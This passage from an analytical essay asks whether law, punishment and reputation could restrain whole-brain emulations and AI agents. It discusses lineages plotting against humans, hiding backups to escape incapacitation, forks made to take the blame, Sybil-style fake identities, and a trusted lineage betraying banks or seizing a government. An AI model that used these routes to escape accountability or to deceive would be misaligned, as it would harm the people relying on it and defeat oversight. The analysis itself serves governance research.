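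Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values have serious drawbacks and do less for coordination than Shulman thinks. Loyalty among animals and in organisations tends to be strong on small scales, as in a team or a firm, and much weaker across a species or a nation. Copies with different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learned into one mind. Resetting every copy to a single trusted version would keep their values the same but slow innovation. Human minds are already well adapted to working in loyal teams, and making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

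Hanson also thinks that emulations could get most of the same benefits through property, contracts and trade. A copy could agree before its creation to run for as long as it could cover its own costs. Lineages would need property rights in any case to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of one person would require little extra effort. He concludes that groups with shared values might become somewhat larger than they are today, but sees no reason for one to take over the world.

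The argument is good against a single worldwide superorganism, but less reassuring about a plot against humans, which would need only enough large lineages to outweigh the others. Hanson accepts that copies of one well-trained worker would coordinate a bit better than strangers. One of his readers also pointed out that what the values are matters more than whether they are shared. Emulations could form a strong superorganism if they agreed only on obeying its leaders, but a million copies who all put themselves first would form a poor one.

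### Do people cooperate only with near equals?

Dearnaley doubts that human cooperation would survive large differences in ability, even without superorganisms. He writes that humans are merely good at forming alliances with approximate equals. If one person can always outwit another, the weaker has little to offer as an ally and little to threaten if the alliance breaks down. In *3. Uploading*, he says the danger begins when one person is perhaps two or three times as intelligent as another.

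Hanson replies that some people are already many times more powerful than others and still obey the law. But a billionaire's or a president's power comes largely from other people's willingness to work for them, so they still depend on others in a way that a lineage that did all its own work would not. Parents are better evidence against Dearnaley, since most treat small children well despite being far more capable. They do so out of love for particular children, though, and nobody knows whether an emulation would feel anything similar for billions of strangers.

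In *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one participant argues that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that uploading would create bigger ones than ever. The reply is that people would put an enormous amount of work into planning once uploading looked practical. That is likely, but the plan would have to take effect before the emulations were strong enough to reject it.

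The ability to cause damage can also protect weak people. In the comments on his essay, Dearnaley suggests that societies have become more equal partly because technology makes sabotage more effective, so that even a few angry, skilled people are too dangerous for a complex society. Emulations would depend on power lines, cooling systems and chip factories that humans could attack. They would therefore have a reason to keep people content, but also a reason to disarm people before they could attack.

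People could foresee the danger and attack the emulations first. Suppose that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, and that if only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. If trade raised the value of peace to 5 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Peace would still require trust, because each side would want to attack if it expected an attack.

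Emulations can trade in this way only if they can own things and make contracts that courts will enforce. In his 1994 essay, Hanson recommended that uploads live and work among ordinary people and borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions, and he warned that treating them as property might be especially unwise. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that both groups should use the same methods to settle disputes among themselves and with each other. Humans would have the most influence over these arrangements early on, when emulations still needed them and trade was worth most to both sides. But owners would also profit most from keeping emulations as property during that period.

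## Can a mind with backups and copies be punished?

Property rights and contracts would protect humans from emulations only if courts could punish an emulation that ignored them. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how the threat of punishment works in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which first appeared as an article in 1968. He treated a potential offender as someone who weighs costs against benefits. In the simplest version, the law deters a crime when

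*p* × *S* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *S* is its severity and *G* is what the offender gains.

In this model, a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a $2,000 fine. Becker concluded that rare but severe punishments were more cost-effective because raising a fine is cheaper than catching more people, as the Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015) explains. Studies of real offenders mostly suggest otherwise.

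### What deters people

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, that the chance of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, for instance, offenders face far harsher courts once they turn 18, but two economists found hardly any drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. But under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, who made this comparison, calculated that such long sentences still probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented.

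One reason may be that an arrest can cost someone their job and their family's respect even if the sentence is short. Prison may also make people more likely to reoffend. Nagin and his colleagues found that, compared with punishments outside prison, it either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2025) ranks the speed of punishment between its certainty and its severity as a deterrent. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, since someone who expects a prison term may prefer to get it over with.

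Even a certain punishment still has to be unpleasant to deter people. In one experiment, courts told people with unpaid fines that they would soon go to jail for a short time if they didn't pay, and many paid. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they named it after the jail cells rather than the certainty of being sent there.

A Danish reform shows how strongly people can respond to a higher chance of detection. In May 2005 Denmark began letting the police take DNA from anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged people in the DNA database rose from 4% to almost 40% by October. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) compared people charged before and after the change. Being in the database cut reoffending in the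 first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, and the effect lasted at least three years. The effect was larger for first-time offenders, while older offenders showed no significant effect.

A DNA database also helps the police solve crimes, which could hide a fall in offending. Anker and colleagues used timing to separate the two effects. A laboratory needs up to about four weeks to process a sample, so a charge that follows very soon after a crime can't have come from a DNA match. If those quick charges become rarer, people are probably committing fewer crimes. Over three years, each 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by about 2.7%. Everyone in the study had already been charged with a crime, so the figure may not apply to other people.

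### Prevention by locking people up

Prison also prevents crime by incapacitation, because a robber in a cell can't rob shops. This effect is hard to separate from deterrence, but the way Milan is policed made it easier. Two police forces patrol the city and swap districts at every shift change. When they are short of cars, crews drive back to headquarters in the centre to hand over, which leaves outlying areas with less cover. *Police Disruption and Performance* (Mastrobuoni, 2015) found that robberies of businesses during shift changes were about 30% less likely to lead to an arrest, and that the whole effect came from robberies far from headquarters.

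The robbers don't seem to have noticed, since they were no more likely to rob distant businesses at those times. The handovers therefore changed the number of arrests without changing anyone's fear of arrest. Mastrobuoni used this to calculate that a 10% increase in policing would cut robberies by about 6.7% through incapacitation alone. Another study had put the total effect at 11%, so incapacitation explained about two-thirds of it and deterrence the rest.

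This calculation is rough because it relies on a guess at how many patrol cars were off the street. Mastrobuoni thought it probably overstated incapacitation, because mobile patrols are harder to notice than stationary officers. An earlier study by Steven Levitt had split the effect about evenly. Mastrobuoni's 2019 version no longer gives the two-thirds figure, but still concludes that incapacitation is the main reason more police means fewer robberies.

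Incapacitation matters so much in Milan because some robbers keep going until they are caught. Only about a third of the groups that got away with a first robbery committed a second, but more than 80% of those that got away with a second went on to a third. If a persistent robber continues until he is arrested, and each robbery has a probability *c* of leading to arrest, he commits on average

1 / *c* robberies.

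Milan's police solved about 15% of these robberies, so a persistent robber would commit an average of 6.7 by the time he was caught. Raising the rate to 16.5% would lower that average to 6.1.

All of this evidence comes from offenders who have one body each. Being caught is unpleasant for them and ends their crimes, but neither would necessarily be true of an emulation. If a thousand copies of an emulation shared what they had seen, they might also learn when the police were slow, which Milan's robbers failed to notice.

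### What deletion would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation can steal something worth 100 and has a 50% chance of being caught. An ordinary person would suffer a penalty worth 1,000 if caught. If a court deleted a copy with an hour-old backup, it would lose only an hour of its life, which might be worth 1.

| Who bears the penalty | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Gain | Result |
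|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | Deterred |
| A copy with an hour-old backup | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | Not deterred |
| The copy's lineage, out of its assets | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | Deterred |

Better detection would not deter the copy, because the expected penalty would rise only to 1 even if the police caught it every time. The finding that certainty matters more than severity comes from people for whom arrest is always unpleasant, so we can infer little from it about a mind that can be indifferent to arrest.

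The loss would be larger for a fast emulation, since one running at 100 times human speed would experience about four days in an hour. But an emulation that planned a crime could save itself just beforehand. If a court could find all the recent backups, it could delete those too, so that the emulation lost a year rather than an hour.

Taking back the stolen goods would not be enough either. If the copy keeps the 100 only when it escapes, its expected gain is still 50, far more than its expected penalty of 0.5. Some gains can't be taken back. A copy that stole a trade secret could send it to the rest of its lineage before the police arrived, and the lineage would profit whatever happened to the thief.

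Video games offer a small-scale comparison, because players' characters come back to life. *More Legal Systems Very Different from Ours*, an essay on the rules players write for themselves, describes a community called the Duchy of Wessex in which killing a character is only an inconvenience. Its laws deal more with players who spoil others' enjoyment, for example by stealing their items or sending them back to the start. This suggests that law among emulations might punish offenders by taking property, work or time that a backup doesn't restore. The evidence is weak, though, because the players also have lives outside the game, where ordinary laws apply.

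### Which copy did it?

A court also has to know whom to punish. Legal scholars have begun to discuss this problem for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law can deter harm by such agents only if it can tell them apart, which is difficult because they have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that a single task may involve dozens of cooperating copies, which a court could treat as one agent or as many. If the court treats two agents with different goals as one, it may punish the wrong one, and the wrongdoer then has no reason to stop.

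Identical twins already pose a similar problem. After thieves robbed the KaDeWe department store in Berlin in 2009, DNA from the scene matched a pair of twins, and the authorities released both because nobody could show which one had been there. Copies of an emulation would be even harder to tell apart, since they would share every password and habit from before they split.

On the other hand, actions on a computer can be recorded better than actions on a street. If every running copy had to register and sign its actions with its own cryptographic key, a court could identify a culprit more reliably than witnesses can identify a masked robber, though much would depend on who controlled the records.

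Even perfect records would not settle who is guilty. Conscious Entities (2015), a philosophy blog, imagines a robot called Crimbot that does something bad, after which engineers move its program into a new body. The program seems to be the guilty party, since nobody would want to punish the old body. But the engineers could load the program into any number of bodies, and it is not obvious that all of those robots would deserve punishment for what one of them did. The blog takes this as a sign that robots lack personal identity and so can't be moral agents. That answer is less convincing for emulated people, because each copy made after the crime would remember committing it and might feel remorse.

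Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman very tentatively suggest a different answer in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). The law already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, even if they have changed a great deal since. Two recent copies may be more alike than one person is at 20 and at 50, so related copies might share responsibility too.

This is persuasive for copies made after the crime, because they come from the mind that chose to commit it. It is much less persuasive for a copy that split off earlier and knew nothing about the crime. That copy might have done the same in the culprit's place, but courts punish people only for what they have done. Backups made between the planning and the crime are a harder case, since the emulation had formed the intention but could still have changed its mind.

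If all the later copies are guilty, a court must still decide how much to punish each. Suppose a mind commits a theft that carries a penalty of 1,000 units, then copies itself until there are 1,000 of it. If the court punishes one copy at random, each has an expected penalty of 1 unit. If it punishes every copy in full, the total penalty for one theft is a million units. Dividing a ten-year prison sentence equally would give each copy less than four days. A fine works better, because the copies can owe it jointly and pay it once.

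An emulation might instead copy itself before the crime and let the copy take the blame. If the two had agreed on this, a court could convict both of conspiracy. But copies that could predict each other would not need to agree, so a prosecutor would have no conspiracy to prove.

### Finding every copy and backup

To incapacitate an emulation that had hidden some backups, the authorities would have to find all of them or stop anyone from running them. If they have a probability *q* of finding each of *n* hidden backups, independently of the others, the probability of finding them all is

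*q*^*n*.

With a 95% chance for each of 20 backups, that is only about 36%. A single missed backup could start the lineage again.

Backups would be fairly easy to hide. The chips needed to run an early emulation would hold roughly 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, so a backup might fit on about 30 to 110 large hard drives. Running the emulation would be much harder to hide, because ten thousand H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. The authorities could incapacitate an early emulation by watching large data centres, even if they never found its backups. This would work less well as hardware improved.

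Bostrom and Shulman think that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any computer that can run a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind, to protect privacy. It would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memory of everything else. But they also think that cryptography might make some things easier to hide, and that a group of copies spread over several countries might survive any one government's actions against it.

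Once the authorities had caught every copy, holding them would be easier than running a prison. An operator could pause them at almost no cost and with no risk of escape. A paused mind experiences nothing, so pausing it would prevent crimes without causing suffering, although the emulation might wake to find that its friends had died and its skills were obsolete.

### Charging the lineage

Charging the penalty to the lineage restores deterrence in the example because the lineage has something to lose. The problem with punishing a single copy resembles one that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People are judgment-proof when they can't pay for the harm they caused. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

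Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves a rich person $5,000 in expected liability, so it is worth buying. It saves someone with $30,000 only $1,500, so they don't buy it. Shavell shows that the problem is smaller if people are liable only when they have been careless. The precaution would then free the poorer person from all liability, saving them $3,000 on average, so they would buy it.

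A newly forked copy might own nothing. Lineages could exploit this by giving their most dangerous work to such copies, much as some companies put risky business into subsidiaries with few assets. Shavell considers several remedies, most of which could be adapted to emulations.

- **Compulsory insurance.** People who want to do something risky must buy cover for the harm it might cause. This works well if the insurer can see how careful they are and charge accordingly. If it can't, they may take less care than if they had no insurance. Insurers might be able to inspect an emulation more closely than any human customer.
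- **Minimum assets.** Only people with enough money may take part. The drawback is that this shuts out some who could afford the expected harm, though not the worst case. A copy might have to hold a deposit before it could do certain jobs.
- **Vicarious liability.** Someone connected to the wrongdoer has to pay, as employers often do for their employees. This reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets and can control the wrongdoer.
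- **Criminal penalties.** Prison may deter people who have no money to lose. For emulations, this remedy has all the difficulties already described.

Vicarious liability, which would hold a lineage liable for what its copies do, seems the most promising approach because the lineage may have both money and influence over them. The lineage would also know its members' weaknesses better than any outside regulator. Similarly, Somali clans and Californian prison gangs have long held members responsible for one another's wrongs.

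Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should treat AI systems as agents without legal personhood and attribute their actions to identifiable human principals, using existing rules such as an employer's liability for employees. This would suit emulations that a company owned or employed, and would give the company a reason to supervise them. But a freed emulation might have no human principal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's call for a new legal entity could be adapted to that case. A lineage might register as something like a company, with funds that a court could seize if any of its copies did harm.

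The objection to collective liability is that it punishes copies that did nothing wrong. Two copies that split twenty subjective years ago may have different friends, jobs and beliefs. The law of war similarly forbids punishing civilians for acts they did not personally commit. A lineage might even be held liable for the acts of a copy that criminals had stolen and forced to work for them.

Collective liability is harder to defend for copies than for shareholders, who lose money when a court fines their company, though most of them had no part in the offence. Shareholders chose to invest, can sell their shares and can't lose more than they put in, whereas copies don't choose their lineage. Collective liability would be fairer if it applied only to a common fund and copies could leave the lineage by paying their share of the fund and taking on their own insurance. Deleting or imprisoning innocent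 copies would be much harder to justify, even if it worked.

Liability can also encourage concealment. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that companies liable for their employees' crimes may avoid looking for those crimes, because what they find could be used against them. A lineage would have the same incentive, and its copies might keep secrets better than strangers would. Courts could counter this by greatly reducing the penalty when a lineage reports its own offender.

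Fines would not deter the most dangerous crimes, such as seizing a government. A lineage of copies can lose only what it owns, so it could not pay for the harm it caused, and if it succeeded it would control the courts.

Some groups might not care about money or survival. Bostrom and Shulman note that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would defeat laws that rely on punishing individuals. They suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created the minds. If a lineage existed to spread a religion, for example, a court might seize the money it had saved for missionaries. That could work, but it comes uncomfortably close to punishing people for their beliefs.

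### What a long-lived mind has to lose

An emulation might in some ways be easier to deter than a human. It could have centuries ahead of it, and a court could lock it up for all of them. How much this matters depends on its patience. If a year of freedom is worth 1 and the discount factor is *δ*, a person with 40 years left would lose

(1 − *δ*^40) / (1 − *δ*)

by going to prison for life, and a mind that could live for ever would lose 1 / (1 − *δ*). At a discount factor of 0.99, the person loses about 33 and the emulation 100. At 0.95, they lose about 17 and 20, so immortality hardly adds anything.

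Evidence from humans suggests that many offenders are fairly impatient, since adding years to an already long sentence deters few of them. An emulation of such a person would start out just as impatient. Careful planners might respond more strongly to the threat of punishment, and they are probably the main concern when the crime is a coup. But the threat would deter them only if the authorities could catch every copy they cared about.

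Punishment could also become extremely cruel. A computer running an emulation at 100 times human speed could put it through a thousand years of solitary confinement in a decade. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison and abuse digital minds without anyone outside knowing. Laws would have to limit sentences in subjective time as well as calendar time.

Emulations might also keep the human fear of death. An emulation could believe that a restored backup would be somebody else, and that its own life would end when the court deleted it. Deletion would then be a severe penalty, however recent the backup. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, hold that an emulation can count as the survival of the person it came from, and that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in staying alive.

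The first emulations may well believe that a copy of them is still them. Mapping a brain currently destroys it, so people who volunteered in the hope of living on would presumably have held that belief already. They would have less reason than most people to fear deletion when a backup existed.

Competition could weaken the fear further. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson's forecast of a society of emulations, most emulations are temporary copies that will be deleted after a short task. Employers would have good reason to copy people who could accept this calmly. A copy with an hour left also has almost nothing to lose from later punishment. Its position is like that of the Brazilian mayors who could not seek re-election, but with far less time for anyone to catch it. A court could still influence a copy that cared about the rest of its lineage.

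Hanson expects emulations to want strong law enforcement for their own benefit. If enforcement were weak, competition would favour lineages that cheated, so honest lineages would gain from courts that could punish copies effectively. They would have less reason to pay for courts that protected humans, unless the same cheats threatened both humans and emulations.

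## Does reputation still work when a mind can fork or change identity?

Courts deal with only a small share of bad conduct. Someone who breaks a promise or does shoddy work will probably never be taken to court, but other people may remember and go elsewhere next time. This restrains people only if others can recognize them later. Humans can't easily change their faces, even if they change their names. An emulation could open a new account with a new virtual face, or send out a copy to do something shameful while the original kept its reputation.

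### When honesty pays

Economists often study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets *R* = 3 if both cooperate and *P* = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* = 5 and the other player gets *S* = 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Now suppose the players meet round after round, and one defection ends trust for good, so that both defect from then on. With a discount factor of *δ*, cooperating for ever is worth *R* / (1 − *δ*), while defecting now is worth *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

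*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

So honesty is worthwhile if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14.

A defector that can change its identity has less to lose. Let *q* be the chance that nobody connects it with what it did, so that others trust it afresh. Defecting is then worth *T* + *δ*(*qR* + (1 − *q*)*P*) / (1 − *δ*), and cooperation pays only when

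*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / ((*T* − *P*) − *q*(*R* − *P*)).

| Chance of a fresh start (*q*) | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 |

When a fresh start is certain, cooperation fails for anyone who discounts the future at all, because a serial cheat can collect 5 from a new victim every round instead of the 3 earned by cooperating.

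Patience offsets much of this. At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is still the better strategy unless the chance of a fresh start is above 89%. An emulation that expected to live for centuries might therefore protect its reputation more carefully than a human would. A fast emulation would be less patient, though, if it discounted by subjective time, like the fast ruler who valued next year's taxes at only 37% of this year's. At that rate, its discount factor between yearly meetings would be 0.37, and it would cheat a human partner even if it could never change its identity. Monthly meetings would raise the discount factor to 0.92.

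### Why newcomers have to pay

People can already change identity easily on the internet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered that she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and later she appeared elsewhere, claiming to be dying of AIDS. After a similar fraud, a group for parents of premature babies began checking newcomers' claims, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

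Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, newcomers replace a share *α* of the players. If players can't change their names, they can all cooperate except with those who cheated in the previous round, and almost nobody cheats. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer.

The remedy is to make newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record of their own. In the model, established players sometimes defect against them. In the example above, a player who is certain of a fresh start after cheating will stay honest if these "dues" lower a newcomer's payoff by at least (*T* − *R*) / *δ*, which is about 2.2 at a discount factor of 0.9. On real trading sites, the newcomer may have to send the goods first or accept a lower price.

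Honest newcomers pay the dues too, and there is no good way around this. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does noticeably better. If full cooperation is worth 1 per round, the average player gets at most about

1 − *α* / (2 − *α*).

The loss is about 3% if players stay for 20 rounds on average and 11% if they stay for five. A society with many short-lived copies would therefore lose more than one whose members stayed for decades, unless the copies could rely on a record made by others.

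An explicit entry fee avoids the mistreatment, but a wealthy lineage might treat it as a small business expense. A fee high enough to deter the rich will keep out some of the poor, such as a newly freed copy with no money.

Cooperation without names is possible in theory. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) gives an example in which a community cooperates although each member knows only what has happened to them personally. Anyone who gets cheated starts cheating others, so distrust spreads until it reaches the original cheat, even if the cheat has changed names. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that this kind of cooperation can survive occasional mistakes, but the mistakes have to be very rare. In a population of a million, an error rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 accidental defections in every round. When economists tested random matching in the laboratory, the players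 developed no cooperative norm, although fixed pairs did.

### What sellers do with a fresh start

Wibral (2014) tested the effect of name changes in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*. Students in Bonn played buyers and sellers for 20 rounds. A buyer could send a seller up to 10 units, which the experimenter tripled, and the seller then decided how much to send back. Buyers rated sellers, and some players joined late so that there were always real newcomers. In some sessions, sellers could erase their ratings and appear as new.

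| Market | Average amount buyers sent | Average return to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that sellers cannot erase | 7.04 | 61% |
| Ratings that sellers can erase | 6.00 | 36% |
| No ratings | 5.16 | 16% |

Some of these differences are of borderline statistical significance, because there were only eight sessions of each kind. But sellers almost certainly erased their records to escape bad ratings. When they could erase them, they did so in 28% of rounds, usually just after their bad ratings had come to outnumber their good ones. About 90% of the sellers who appeared to be new were old ones who had erased their records. Buyers who trusted these sellers lost 10% on average, while those who trusted real newcomers earned a 40% return.

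Buyers sent less to new sellers, but still enough to make cheating profitable. Sellers with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 a round, compared with 18.39 for those with mostly good ones. So the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model may not appear on their own, even when people have good reason to demand them. Still, many sellers rarely changed identity and treated buyers well, which fits the evidence that some people are honest even when cheating would earn them more.

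Real businesses also drop bad names. McDevitt's *Names and Reputations* (2011) found that plumbing firms with complaint records one standard deviation above average were 133% more likely to change their names. Firms with longer track records were less likely to do so, presumably because they had more to lose. His *"A" Business by Any Other Name* (2011) found that firms using several names received more complaints. These findings are correlations, but they are consistent with Wibral's experiment.

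Banning someone doesn't necessarily keep them out. EcommerceBytes' *Alleged Art Forger Says It's Easy to Get Back Selling on eBay* describes a man who said that eBay had banned him for life and that he had opened a new account. This is one man's boast, but a newspaper had found him selling again. An emulation would find this at least as easy, because it has no home address or bank history unless someone requires it to have one.

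### One mind posing as many

A cheat can also use many names at once instead of replacing a bad one, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In a network that relies on agreement among its members, one party might register a thousand accounts and outvote everyone else. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all parties having equal computing resources.

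The same trick can create a good reputation from nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents that do business across organisations, gives the example of an agent that registers several identities and uses them to raise its own score. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, cite a proof that no useful reputation score can resist fake identities if it treats all identities alike. Some accounts therefore have to count for more because somebody has checked who is behind them.

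Copies of an emulation would be harder to deal with than fake accounts, since each really is a separate mind. A hundred copies could hold a hundred conversations at once, pass any test of being a person and sincerely recommend one another. They need not lie, because they share the same tastes and the same blind spots. The useful question is how independent they are. If the opinions of *n* copies correlate at *r*, they are worth about

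*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, recommendations from 1,000 siblings are worth about two from strangers. Anyone reading the recommendations would have to know that they came from siblings, however.

### Copies made to take the blame

An emulation could fork, have the new copy cheat someone, then delete the copy and keep the proceeds. If *q* is the chance that nobody traces the deed to the lineage, the earlier formula still applies. Deleting the copy makes tracing harder because the copy was the only inside witness. The original could also arrange never to learn the details, like the people who avoided finding out how their choices affected a stranger.

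Fraud requires a victim who trusts the fraudster, and a fork with no record will get little trust if people are sensible. If the fork uses its lineage's name to win trust and then commits fraud, the lineage's reputation suffers. But reputation offers no protection against crimes that need no trust, such as breaking into a computer, so law and security still have to deal with those.

The scheme also needs a willing fork. The fork starts with the same character as the original, so someone who wouldn't be willing to both commit fraud and die for it can't count on their copy to agree. A fork might decide to keep the money, or threaten to expose the original unless it could go on living. The scheme would work best for someone who was dishonest but unusually loyal to their own copies, and the people choosing whom to scan should worry about that combination. At first, running a second emulation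 would cost at least $20,000 an hour, which would also rule out most petty frauds.

A lineage could try to disown a copy that had misbehaved in its name. Its other members might say, perhaps truthfully, that the copy split off three years ago and had since come under bad influences. But a guilty lineage would say the same, so the statement alone is no evidence. Customers would learn more from actions that a guilty lineage would be reluctant to take, such as handing over the copy's logs or repaying the victim before anyone demands it. The time since the copy split off also matters. If it forked an hour before the fraud, its siblings can hardly claim to differ from it in ways that should matter to a customer.

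### When there is no next round

A copy that knows it will be deleted after its current task has a discount factor of zero, because it has no next round. If it is selfish, it takes the 5. The same problem can affect earlier tasks. Suppose both players know that the copy will perform ten tasks. It has no selfish reason to be honest in the tenth, so its partner won't trust it then, whatever happens in the ninth. The copy therefore has no selfish reason to be honest in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier task.

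This could be the usual case, since *The Age of Em* describes a world in which most emulations are temporary copies. Reputation works better when a copy's end is uncertain, but not by much if the chance of continuing is low. A copy with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 50% chance of another round has an effective discount factor of 0.475, just below the threshold.

People don't behave as badly at the end as the theory predicts. In Wibral's market with permanent ratings, the average return to buyers fell from about 63% to 17% in the last round but stayed positive. Of 34 sellers who received money in a final round, 11 sent back at least half of the tripled amount, although they could gain nothing by it. An emulation would inherit whatever restrained these sellers. But some emulations might behave like the other 23, or like the sellers who planned to erase their ratings. When sellers who planned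 this kept an identity for a few rounds, they usually treated buyers well at first and then made them lose money in that identity's last round.

Unlike a copy facing deletion, a student leaving an experiment is about to return to ordinary life. Some copies might become more generous when they are about to die, and others might feel they owe nothing to the world that is deleting them. The experiment doesn't show which reaction is more common.

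### A name that thousands share

Reputation can work better among copies than among humans because copies resemble one another. A shopkeeper cheated by a stranger learns almost nothing about the next stranger, but if a copy cheats her, she learns something about all the other copies of the same mind. Suppose one lineage (a mind and its copies) in ten cheats in 20% of its dealings and the rest cheat in 1%. After a single fraud, the chance that the copy comes from a bad lineage rises from 10% to 69%. After 20 honest dealings instead, it falls from 10% to about 0.2%, and 20 copies working together could complete those dealings in one afternoon.

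The same reasoning gives a lineage a lot to lose. Suppose that one of its *n* copies considers cheating once, and that with probability *d* others would trace the act and stop trusting all of them. With the payoffs used earlier, cheating harms the lineage as a whole when

*δ* ≥ 1 / (1 + *dn*).

The minimum patience needed for honesty is the familiar 0.5 for a single person whom others always identify. It falls to about 0.09 for a lineage of 1,000 with only a 1% chance of being traced, so even a very impatient lineage would want its members to be honest.

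Even a copy about to be deleted might then behave well. If the copy would gain 2 units by cheating and exposure would lose the lineage 20,000 units of business, the copy needs to care only one ten-thousandth as much about the lineage's losses as about its own gains. Robin Hanson expects copies of the same person to have stronger reasons to cooperate than relatives do. A dying parent often cares about the family name, and a copy might care similarly about siblings who share its memories. Companies are in a roughly similar position, since an employee in their last week can still damage the firm's name and the firm has reasons to prevent it.

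Economists have also studied names as assets that people can sell. As Friedman and Resnick explain, Steven Tadelis showed in 2000 that someone who can privately sell their name when they leave a market has a reason to protect its reputation until then. In a field experiment that Wibral describes, eBay buyers paid 8% more for old postcards from a seller with an excellent record than for matching ones from newer accounts. According to Marvel and Ye's *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), being able to sell a trademark postpones the reward for good work until retirement, which makes the reward worth less to impatient people. A temporary copy couldn't spend the money from selling its name, but it could leave the name to its lineage.

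A drawback of trade in names is that the buyer may be worse than the seller. In an earlier model by Tadelis, more skilled people sell their names to less skilled people, so customers learn less from a good name, though they still learn something. A lineage with an excellent record might likewise sell its name to one that could never have earned it.

More seriously, a shared name gives poor protection against a planned betrayal, though it protects well against petty cheating. The threshold of 0.09 applies when only one copy cheats. If all 1,000 cheat in the same round, they gain 1,000 times as much but still lose only one name, and the threshold returns to 0.5. If the prize for betrayal is 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.89. Wibral mentions eBay sellers of baseball cards who built up good ratings and then failed to deliver on many auctions at once. A lineage that had spent years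 earning trust in banks and ministries could do the same on a far larger scale, and its spotless record would have given no warning.

Employers might also hesitate to rely on one lineage, because the shared stake that makes its name valuable could also give members a reason to hide each other's misconduct. Hanson notes that modern firms and cities have given up the extra cooperation that strong family clans offer to gain flexibility, and he expects organisations to be wary of copy clans too. Employers may prefer a mixed workforce whose members have no common name to defend and would report one another. Athey, Calvano and Jha (2016), in *A Theory of Community Formation and Social Hierarchy*, suggest that where cheating and leaving are easy, people can instead stay loyal to small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Emulations could do this too, but they would have to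 refuse much of the business that copying makes possible.

### What a register of identities would need

All of these benefits depend on others being able to tell which lineage a copy belongs to. Nobody has built a register for emulations, but engineers are working on similar ones for AI agents. Hu and colleagues think that reputation can't work for agents based on language models, partly because such agents don't durably learn from punishment, and their owners can swap the underlying model while keeping the name. An emulation would remember being shunned and would probably mind, but someone could still easily copy and discard it, as they can an agent. Hu and colleagues call one result "fork laundering", in which someone clones and modifies a trusted agent, and the clone benefits from its likeness to the original.

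The first requirement is one entry for each lineage. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each human a single credential, in World ID's case by checking the person's body. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't carry over to AI agents, which have no body to check, and that no current standard can guarantee that agents are distinct. Lineages might be easier to count than people or agents, because each begins with a whole-brain scan, which requires a large laboratory. A registrar could be present at the scan. But somebody who stole the data could start an unregistered branch, so data centres would also have to refuse to run unregistered minds.

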